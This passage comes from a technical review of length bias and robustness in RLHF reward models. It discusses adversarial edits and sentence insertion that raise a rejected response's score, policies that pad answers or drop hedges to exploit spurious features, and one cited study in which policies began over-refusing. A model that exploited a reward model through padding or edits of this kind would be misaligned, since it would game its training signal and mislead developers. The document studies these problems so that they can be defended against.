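### Length as a tie-breaker

Suppose the content clearly favours one response in half of a dataset's pairs, and a reward model that judges only by content agrees with the annotators on 90% of those pairs. In the other half, the responses are about equally good, and the same model agrees with the annotators only 55% of the time. Always choosing the longer response matches the annotators' choice 65% of the time in both halves.

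If the errors from content and length are independent, the best prediction adds their log-odds. Clear content contributes $\log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20$, unclear content 0.20 and length 0.62. The most accurate reward model for this dataset therefore follows content when it is clear and length when it is not.

| Reward model | Clear pairs | Unclear pairs | Overall | Overall, with the loser of every unclear pair padded |
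|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length as tie-breaker | 90% | 65% | 77.5% | 45% |
| Content only | 90% | 55% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 65% | 65% | 65% | 32.5% |

Ignoring length lowers accuracy by five points on ordinary pairs. But if someone pads every losing response until it is the longer one, a model that breaks ties by length gets every unclear pair wrong and falls to 45%, while the content-only model stays at 72.5%. Padding the loser in 15% of the unclear pairs, or 8% of all pairs, is enough to cancel the five-point advantage. A held-out test normally contains no deliberate padding, so it measures the accuracy lost by ignoring length but not the robustness gained.

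Robustness does not always reduce accuracy. A reward model that judged only by length would gain 7.5 points by switching to content. The effect also depends on the test set. If the longer response won only half the time, the model that breaks ties by length would score 70% and the content-only model 72.5%. This may be why some of the methods described earlier show no loss. RRM and Adv-RM both raised average accuracy on RewardBench, and the sum-to-zero penalty left overall accuracy on RM-Bench almost unchanged.

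### Attack success and accuracy, measured together

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured robustness and accuracy on the same models. They studied reward models alongside two kinds of search model: retrievers, which find passages by comparing vectors, and rerankers, which read the query and a passage together and reorder the results. They used five attacks:

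- Crude edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps, known as HotFlip, use the network's own gradients to find replacement tokens that raise the score.
- Plausible swaps take their replacements from a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words around them.
- Sentence insertion adds an unrelated sentence to a good text and succeeds if the score rises at all.
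- Query insertion copies the search query into an irrelevant passage, and applies only to retrievers and rerankers.

For the reward models, the first three attacks start from a rejected response and succeed when its score passes that of the chosen one. Each search runs for up to 512 steps and scores 256 variants per step. The attacks target the rejected responses to 100 prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, all of which the models ranked correctly before the attack.

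The defences train on the same kinds of change. For crude edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, the researchers make a single alteration to each response $y$ and add to the loss

$$w\,\max\big(0,\ r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where $y'$ is the altered response and $w$ sets the strength. The penalty is zero unless the alteration raises the score. Another defence, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the token embeddings a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss and trains on the shifted version. A fifth teaches the model to give paraphrases equal scores.

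The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The attack columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last two columns show preference accuracy on RewardBench 2 and on PPE, a collection of human preferences. Cells with three numbers show results for weak, medium and strong training.

| Trained against | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
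|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 | 95 | 99 | 65.3 | 61.3 |
| Crude edits | 87 / 67 / 30 | 94 / 88 / 70 | 99 / 96 / 95 | 64.3 / 64.7 / 65.7 | 61.1 / 61.4 / 61.6 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 88 / 74 / 30 | 94 / 68 / 42 | 99 / 97 / 90 | 64.3 / 64.8 / 64.6 | 61.1 / 61.5 / 61.1 |
| Shifted embeddings (PGD) | 84 / 89 / 86 | 94 / 93 / 91 | 98 / 98 / 97 | 65.7 / 65.8 / 65.0 | 60.9 / 60.9 / 60.6 |
| Inserted sentences | 90 / 85 / 85 | 95 / 92 / 93 | 98 / 98 / 98 | 65.7 / 65.8 / 67.3 | 61.3 / 61.0 / 61.2 |
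| Paraphrase | 86 / 93 / 92 | 93 / 94 / 96 | 98 / 99 / 99 | 64.5 / 64.6 / 64.3 | 61.0 / 60.7 / 61.2 |
| All but paraphrase, medium | 63 | 65 | 97 | 65.1 | 60.7 |

Strong training against gradient-guided swaps more than halved the success of that attack and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on RewardBench 2 and 0.2 on PPE. No setting lowered accuracy by more than about a point on either benchmark, and an 8-billion-parameter model with the combined training scored slightly higher than its untreated counterpart (71.4% against 70.3% on RewardBench 2). The drops were likely to be small because Tamber and colleagues chose each method's weak and strong settings to keep the loss on held-out preference pairs below the untreated model's. The sweep therefore can't show how accuracy would fall under heavier training.

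Plausible swaps remained the most effective attack. After the combined training, they still succeeded 97% of the time, and the average number of edits rose only from 49 to 83. They also produce the most readable text of the three searches, so they come closest to what a policy might write. Some of these successes may not be errors, because a replacement word can improve a response. In one of the paper's examples, the edits to a harmful answer added a warning that the content was illegal.

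Sentence insertion is the test closest to padding. Inserting an unrelated sentence raised the untreated model's score for a good response in 2.33% of trials, and training on inserted sentences cut this to 0.03%. Shifting embeddings did not reliably protect against insertion (4.0%, 2.0% and 4.0% at the three strengths), which fits the earlier point that a ball around the embeddings excludes added words. A policy can try many sentences, and if each had an independent 2.33% chance of raising the score, at least one in 100 would do so about 90% of the time. The sentences came from web pages and Wikipedia, so the test also leaves out on-topic filler and stock summaries.

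Larger models were not consistently more robust. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which as far as they know had no adversarial training. Crude edits succeeded on 86% of responses with the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% with the 3-billion one and 84% with the 8-billion one. Inserted sentences worked most often on the largest model. The 3-billion Skywork model resisted crude edits and plausible swaps better than the adversarially trained model of the same size in the table. Skywork trained it on 26 million preference pairs, so better data may improve robustness as much as adversarial training does.

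Tamber and colleagues show, for a retriever rather than a reward model, that a weak attack would have made the defences look far better. Training on crude edits cut the success rate of a search with 64 variants per step and 128 steps from 72% of passages to 9%. It cut the success rate of the full search, which tries 16 times as many variants, only from 99.7% to 78%.

The researchers also trained 8-billion-parameter policies with the reward models. A language-model judge chose the policy from the combined, medium-strength reward model in 46% of comparisons and the one from the untreated reward model in 40% to 43%, depending on the KL penalty. This improvement is small, and the verdicts were not corrected for length. The robust reward models also kept policies closer to their starting point. Medium and strong training produced policies of about equal quality, although the strongly trained reward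 model was less accurate.

### More noise and fewer correct rankings

A certified method lets the developer control the tradeoff between radius and accuracy directly by setting the noise level. Under Gaussian smoothing, if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the largest certifiable radius is 3.81σ, where σ is the noise level, so doubling the noise doubles that radius. But noise also hides details that some rankings depend on.

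Suppose one number in the embeddings decides a ranking. The ranking stays correct while that number moves by less than some amount in either direction, and flips beyond it. Compare a sturdy ranking that tolerates a shift of 10 with a delicate one that tolerates a shift of 1:

| Noise σ | Sturdy ranking, certified radius | Delicate ranking, noisy copies correct | Delicate ranking, certified radius |
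|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 99.99% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 95.4% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3.81 | 68.3% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.62 | 38.3% | None: the vote is wrong |

Increasing σ from 0.25 to 2 multiplies the certified radius of the noise-tolerant ranking by eight, but makes the noise-sensitive ranking, which was correct, incorrect. Retraining the network on noisy inputs can recover some accuracy, but it cannot restore information that the noise has removed. Pairs where the preference depends on a single word are likely to be among the first to be misranked.

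Deleting tokens has an extra drawback for length bias, because it removes content faster than it hides length. At a deletion rate of 0.99, a 300-token response keeps about three tokens and a 600-token response about six. Both fragments have little content left, but the one from the longer response has more tokens in about 80% of draws. A reward model trained on such fragments could learn to rely on length even more than before, and the certificate would then protect a vote that favours the longer response.

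### When people want the longer answer

The tie-breaker example treated length as a shortcut. If the 65% reflects what readers really want, a reward model that ignores length is worse. Zhao and colleagues, whose method removes the link between length and score, acknowledge that the true correlation may not be zero, because people often prefer detailed explanations and sometimes ask for them.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues studied language models as judges. They split a response's win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the response. In their experiments, length affected the verdict through information mass. On that account, a longer response deserves credit for an added explanation but not for repeated sentences.

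Responses can also grow longer when no annotator compares them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a study in which a policy trained on a written checklist produced longer answers. Criteria based on whether something is present carried 90.2% of the checklist's weight, and longer responses met more of them. Some of the extra material was presumably useful, but some probably served only to meet a criterion.

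Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured what happens when a developer removes length altogether. They trained reward models on WebGPT with balanced data, with ODIN, and with their own method, which lets the value of length depend on the prompt. Their method adds a third head to ODIN's two. This head reads only the prompt and outputs a weight $g(x)$, which gives the score

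$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\,r_L(x,y).$$

The weight on length can then be large for an open-ended request for an explanation and small for a narrow factual question. In the last column, GPT-4o compares each trained policy with the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, and the remaining comparisons are ties.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer response | Errors when people chose the shorter response | Policy's average length | Wins / losses |
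|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| Prompt-dependent | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

Removing length lowered accuracy by three to four points, close to the five in the tie-breaker example. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if annotators chose the longer response. Errors on these pairs more than doubled, and *Reward Bias Substitution* repeats that finding as evidence of harm. But any correction that reduces a preference for length will make more errors on these pairs, whether or not the questions called for long answers. The loss in overall accuracy is better evidence, although accuracy still measures agreement with annotators who may overvalue length.

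The prompt-dependent model recovers the lost accuracy on WebGPT, but it doesn't always beat an ordinary reward model. It was more accurate on Anthropic's dialogue data (65.1% against 63.4%) but less accurate on Stack Exchange (59.1% against 60.7%), and slightly less accurate with two other base models. It beat balancing and ODIN in all these comparisons, so making the treatment of length depend on the prompt clearly reduces the loss of accuracy. However, the model cannot distinguish a real preference for detail from an annotator's habit, because $g(x)$ learns from the same labels. If annotators overrate long answers to open-ended questions, the prompt head will learn to overrate them too.

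*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) relies on explicit requests instead. It first tests how much ordinary reward models use the prompt. In its OpenAssistant test data, people had chosen the longer response in 59.8% of pairs, and six reward models had accuracies between 56% and 64%. When the researchers replaced every prompt with "empty prompt", accuracy was 58% to 65%, and the models made the same choice in at least 88% of cases. Much of their accuracy on this test therefore did not depend on the prompt.

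The same reward models scored about 50% when they had to recognise which of two responses obeyed a stated length limit. Training directly on such limits fixed that but made the models worse at judging quality. Cai and colleagues therefore hold the response fixed and vary the prompt:

1. Take a preferred response and add a length limit that it breaks to the prompt. The response should score higher under the original prompt.
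2. Take a rejected response and add a limit that it satisfies. The response should score higher under the new prompt.

For the padded Moon answer, the first kind of limit might be "answer in at most 20 words". The same response appears on both sides of the pair, so the network can't distinguish the sides by response length and has to compare that length with the request. Like other length-matched pairs, though, these don't directly reduce a length bonus the network has already learned. Cai and colleagues still report that their reward models judge quality better than ODIN, and that policies trained with the matching version of DPO write shorter and better responses. The method is least useful for ordinary prompts, which seldom state a length.

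The objection also applies to evaluation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) explains how benchmarks such as AlpacaEval compute a length-controlled win rate. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from length and other features, then predict again without the length term. If readers valued some of the extra length, this calculation removes that value too.

### Preference accuracy and the trained policy

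Recent evidence suggests that a reward model's accuracy is at best a rough guide to the policy it produces, so losing a few points of accuracy may matter less than it seems.

*R-Align* (2026) examined generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Across three benchmarks, the accuracy of their verdicts had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policies. On one of the benchmarks, a score that also assessed the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. Accuracy on that benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76%, and such a narrow range tends to lower the correlation. These results show that accuracy does not distinguish good reward models from one another, but it would still rule out a very bad one.

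*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters trained with the same recipe. RewardBench scores tracked reward-model quality overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better policy. Susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by producing longer outputs, while output length stayed much more stable with the largest one. Larger reward models helped here, unlike in the experiments by Tamber and colleagues, but those compared much smaller models and used direct attacks.

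Policy quality also depends on the match between the reward model and the policy. In the PPO experiments of *RewardBench 2* (2025), it dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. A benchmark score on a fixed audit distribution cannot reflect either mismatch. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap", and claims to narrow it with a test built around individual users' preferences.

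Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a theoretical reason for the weak link. Preference accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but in training the effect of an error depends on how likely the policy is to write the response. In the simplest version of their model, the tendency to produce response $y$ grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

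where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose a good response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has 0.5 and 50%, and a poor one has 0 and 49%. The average reward is 0.26. The good response grows at a rate of 0.0074 and the mediocre one at 0.12, about 16 times as fast, so the policy first moves towards mediocrity.

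If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response 0, it can no longer distinguish it from the poor one, so its accuracy falls. But the error improves training, because the good response now grows at 0.0099 while the mediocre one shrinks. Shang and colleagues prove that attraction to mediocre responses can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Errors can also cause harm without reward hacking, by making a poor response attractive enough to slow progress.

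Under their theory, some errors are also harmless, such as a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes. This offers limited reassurance about rare kinds of padding, because the proof requires the response's starting probability to be very small, and the highest probability it allows shrinks exponentially as training continues. With a scoring error of 1, feature vectors of length 1, one unit of training time and a tolerance of 1%, the probability must be below about one in a million. A style of padding that appears in 1% of responses is far too common for the guarantee to apply.

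Shang and colleagues used these ideas to weight wrong rankings by the harm they do. The weighted measures usually predicted the trained policy better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation could still be weak. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites earlier work in which pessimistic evaluations predicted policies better than average scores did. Both findings favour testing for a reward model's worst failures. A developer who gives up a few points of average accuracy to remove one large failure may well get a better policy, as in the padded column of the tie-breaker table.

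### The cost of reweighting updates

SignCert-PO changes how training uses the reward model's scores but not the reward model itself. Its accuracy on preference benchmarks therefore stays the same, and the tradeoff appears in the policy.

Some of the accuracy loss comes from slower learning. In the earlier batch of ten responses, even the most secure response kept only 60% of its advantage. A higher learning rate could make up for the smaller updates, but it would also enlarge the reversed updates.

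Reversing updates can misdirect training. In a group of two, the higher-scoring response has the positive advantage, so the update points the right way exactly when the ranking is correct. Suppose the method reverses the update for every unclear pair in the tie-breaker example. On ordinary responses, the tie-breaker ranks 65% of those pairs correctly, so only 35% of the reversed updates point the right way. If the policy has padded every losing response, the ranking is always wrong and reversal corrects every update. With updates of equal size, reversal helps only when the policy has padded the loser in more than 23% of the unclear pairs. Dropping the unclear pairs would avoid the harm in ordinary training but lose the correction when padding is common.

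Other changes to the training objective can also make the policy worse, even when the reward model stays the same. In Wang, Liu and Blanchet's experiments, the worst-case objective produced a worse policy than ordinary GRPO with the same proxy reward model.

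## Why passing a test does not show that a bias is gone

Subtracting the length bonus in the Moon example put the correct answer first again, with a score of 2.0 against 1.3 for the padded wrong answer. But the corrected score still adds 0.5 for each unit of template style, so a policy trained on it can raise the wrong answer's score by adding more headings and stock phrases. With three units of template style, the wrong answer scores 2.3 and ranks first. A test on only the original three responses would show that the correction had worked and miss this failure.

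In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Max Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one spurious feature from a reward can push the policy towards another. They call this failure reward bias substitution and argue that the usual tests of a correction cannot detect it.

### Audit responses and policy responses

Developers usually test a correction on an audit distribution, but the trained policy writes different responses. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

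$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At $\beta = 0.5$, each extra point multiplies this factor by about 7. The policy therefore concentrates on high-scoring responses, which may be rare or missing in the audit data.

To measure how much a score depends on features such as length or confidence, Lamparth and colleagues fit the best linear approximation $r \approx \sum_k g_k\phi_k$ to the audit responses. Here $\phi_k$ is the value of feature $k$ and $g_k$ is its coefficient. The standard correction, a projection, subtracts one term:

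$$r' = r - g_i\,\phi_i.$$

Refitting $r'$ on the same responses gives a coefficient of exactly zero for feature $i$ and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The corrected reward model must pass a test for this bias on the audit data, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the correction.

### Five outcomes of a correction

To find out what a correction did, we compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The outcome depends on whether true reward changed and whether the average of some other spurious feature changed:

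| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

There are five outcomes, counting the two kinds of substitution as one. A feature counts as spurious here if it does not help predict true reward on the audit responses once the prompt and the other features are known. Length is often not spurious by this definition, because longer answers can be more complete.

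The definition of "substitution" counts any change in a second bias, even a decrease, although the word suggests that the second bias grows as the first one shrinks. A correction that made answers shorter, better and less sycophantic would count as a contaminated success.

The outcome can also depend on which audit responses the developer chose. In one simulation, the score rose with length plus the square of length, measured in standard deviations. The fitted coefficient was 1.0 on audit responses of average length but −1.4 on responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter, where the correction meant to remove the length bias added a bonus for length. Changing only the audit responses changed the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

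### Why no audit score can separate the outcomes

The paper's impossibility theorem fixes the audit distribution, reward model, correction, true reward, features and $\beta$. It shows that there are four starting policies for which the same correction leads to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, respectively. Every score computed on the audit distribution is identical in all four cases, including preference accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and anything else computed from the audit responses' original scores, corrected scores, features and true rewards. Perfect labels would not help, because these scores can already use the true reward.

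The proof describes each response by its length, confidence and quality, which all follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. True reward is quality alone. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. In the audit data the three are independent, but in a starting policy they may be correlated. For a linear reward with weights $c$, training moves the policy's average features to $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations in the starting policy. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by $-1/\beta$ times its correlation with length, and the same holds for quality. With $\beta = 1$:

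| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing a length bonus helps if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be worse, but it makes the policy worse if they tend to be better, because the bonus was then improving quality by accident. The audit data don't show how length correlates with quality in the starting policy's answers.

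In the row for harmful substitution, confidence falls, so the policy has not exchanged length for confidence. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence would rise and the rest of the proof would still work. A negative correlation is also realistic, since hedging may be what makes a policy's long answers long. In either version, the change in confidence comes entirely from its correlation with length and does not depend on how much the reward model values confidence. The paper's description of "optimization pressure" moving from one feature to another therefore fits this example only loosely.

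The framework rests on several assumptions:

- Rewards and features are bounded. The proof restricts its bell curves to a large box to satisfy this.
- No feature duplicates a combination of the others.
- Each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. This is only roughly true of text, since a ten-word answer has no room for fifty bullet points.
- Training reaches the exact optimum in the formula above.

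The proof also needs audit responses that differ from those of the starting policy. If a developer samples the audit responses from the starting policy and knows $\beta$, they can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and estimate both changes without training anything. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception, and add that the estimates become unreliable when the trained policy often produces responses that the starting policy rarely does. If scores are normally distributed and training raises their average by three standard deviations, 100,000 weighted responses carry about as much information as 12 drawn from the trained policy.

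Audit scores still have some use despite the theorem. The paper cites an experiment in which Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policies was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Accuracy predicted policy quality fairly well, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced substantially different policies.

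Halving every reward score leaves the rankings, and so preference accuracy, unchanged, but the policy trained on those scores behaves as if the KL penalty had doubled. A bias correction usually changes how widely the scores spread, so it can strengthen or weaken training in a way that no ranking test will detect.

### What a sufficient test measures

The sufficiency theorem states that a test can always identify the outcome if it also measures true reward and the spurious features on responses from both trained policies. The proof is short because these quantities define the table of outcomes. The change in true reward gives the row, and the changes in the other spurious features give the column.

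The theorem specifies what developers should measure but doesn't make true reward easier to measure. It also takes the list of spurious features as given, and a policy might exploit one that isn't listed. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel".

Measured changes are never exactly zero, so by default the paper treats a change within the margin of statistical error as zero. This makes it easier to conclude from a noisy experiment that nothing else changed. If average confidence has a standard error of 0.05, a rise of 0.09 counts as no change at the 95% level. The paper also allows a tolerance set as a fraction of the feature's original value, which would not widen with noise.

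### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the recent reward models described earlier. They subtracted a length penalty from its score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}.$$

They used $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value and 600 training steps per run. They then gave the policies 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also stated how likely it was to be right. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals:

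| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Answers changed after the user objects | 72% | 67% (63–71) | 71% (67–75) | 70% (66–75) |

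The penalty shortened responses as intended, and MMLU accuracy stayed the same. But at $\lambda = 8$, TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower than without the penalty. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty had neither effect, which is good evidence that the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU accuracy would have missed both effects and called the correction a success.

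Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution of confidence for length, but the evidence for substitution is weaker than the evidence for lower accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Without the 4-point rise in confidence, the result would count as overcorrection.

Their proposed mechanism is plausible. Language models often write more when they are unsure because they add qualifications, which a length penalty encourages them to drop. Reward models may favour the unqualified answers, since Fein and colleagues found that these models can rank a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. However, the experiment did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, or measure how often the policies declined to answer. It covers one policy, one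 reward model and one set of training prompts. The wide interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ suggests that the four runs differed considerably.

In a study the paper cites, Yuchun Miao and colleagues (2025) used a similar length penalty with PPO on three other language models. Win rates still fell late in training, and the policies had begun to refuse too many requests. Miao and colleagues did not compare the refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them.

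Sycophancy is another feature that a length penalty might increase. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people who, according to other users, had behaved badly. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. But in the GRPO experiment, the policies did not give in to objections significantly more often under the penalty. The two measurements concern different kinds of sycophancy, and the Reddit analysis is only observational.

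### Two published corrections under best-of-64

The same researchers retested two existing length corrections on five reward models. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the typical score for a response's length. The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction in the last-layer feature vector that separates long responses from short ones. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt. The researchers fitted both corrections on some of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

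On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when all responses were pooled. Best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, however, and there the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The win rates below are length-controlled and compare responses selected with the corrected and original reward models:

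| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
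| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration gave three of the four recent reward models a stronger length bias than before, now in favour of short responses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it strengthened the bias in all four, but in favour of long responses. The accuracy of the GSM8K answers selected with the Allen Institute model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

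Pooling can produce this effect when prompts differ. Suppose prompts with answers 100 tokens longer also have scores one point higher, perhaps because of their subject, while within a prompt, 100 extra tokens add only 0.2 points. If most of the variation in length is between prompts, calibration will subtract nearly one point per 100 tokens, turning the 0.2-point bonus within each prompt into a penalty of about 0.8. Lamparth and colleagues recommend fitting the correction to differences within each prompt, which would avoid this.

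Even the correlation within prompts predicts quality poorly in these results. Among the calibrated reward models, the smallest Skywork model had the strongest remaining length bias and also the highest win rate. Removing the direction almost eliminated the Allen Institute model's length bias but gave the lowest win rate in the table. Most of the differences in win rate are small.

The comparison may also be slightly unfair to calibration. The researchers used one default calibration strength for every reward model, while Huang and colleagues let users tune it. Three of the five researchers had also helped develop the competing method.

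### The survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded without changing another spurious feature. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the fall appeared only in the retests above. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure how a trained policy's true reward changed. None of the 30 measured the confidence stated in a policy's responses, although it is one of the features a length penalty seems most likely to affect.

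Most of these works predate the standard that the survey applies. The survey shows that evidence is missing, not that the corrections failed. The retests do not meet the standard either, because they measured only length and quality. The four reward models that improved after the direction was removed could therefore be clean or contaminated successes, as the paper acknowledges.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to the paper or an independent replication of its experiments, but the paper is recent.

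### The tests that the paper recommends

For anyone who claims to have removed a bias, Lamparth and colleagues recommend the following:

- Use the original and corrected reward models for best-of-N or a short reinforcement-learning run. Report how true quality changes, along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Judge quality by a method that does not share the reward model's criteria.
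- Repeat the comparison with at least two starting policies from different model families.
- Fit the correction on at least two kinds of audit data, such as human labels and labels from a language model, and check whether the outcome is the same.
- Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, since rankings do not show a change of scale.
- If quality does not improve, try weaker versions of the correction.

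If correcting for length lowers quality, trying weaker corrections can show why. Suppose that removing the whole length bonus lowers quality by 1 point, but removing 40% of it raises quality by 0.8 points. The full correction was too strong, and a weaker one will work. If every strength lowers quality, the correction is probably removing something useful.

Testing two starting policies and two reward models, with four seeds per combination, already takes 16 training runs. Best-of-N sampling takes much less compute, but it may miss behaviour that emerges only in training. Like experiments with a gold reward model, both approaches need a judge that does not share the reward model's biases.

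### Whether a certified radius avoids the problem

*Reward Bias Substitution* uses "certify" to mean collecting enough evidence to classify a correction's outcome as successful. This kind of certification is a statistical claim about a policy's average behaviour on a list of measured features, whereas a certified radius concerns a single decision.

A radius computed on audit responses has the same limitation as other audit scores. In the impossibility proof, only the starting policy varies, while the reward model and the audit responses stay fixed. The radii on those responses and the certified accuracy are therefore the same in all four cases.

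SignCert-PO computes its radii on the policy's own responses, which avoids the mismatch between audit and policy. But its radius depends only on the reward model, so we can't use it to tell whether the policy is improving. We can check this in the example from the proof by treating length, confidence and quality as the feature vector. The cases of success and overcorrection differ only in whether length's correlation with quality is −0.5 or +0.5. The corrected reward gives length no weight, so reversing the sign of every length value changes neither a response's advantage nor the size of its feature deviation. The radii therefore have the same distribution in both cases, although true reward rises in one and falls in the other.

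A deletion certificate for padding would still hold no matter how the policy changed, if it were computed for each new comparison, but it covers only added tokens. The policy could raise its score in other ways, such as by deleting "probably" from a wrong answer.
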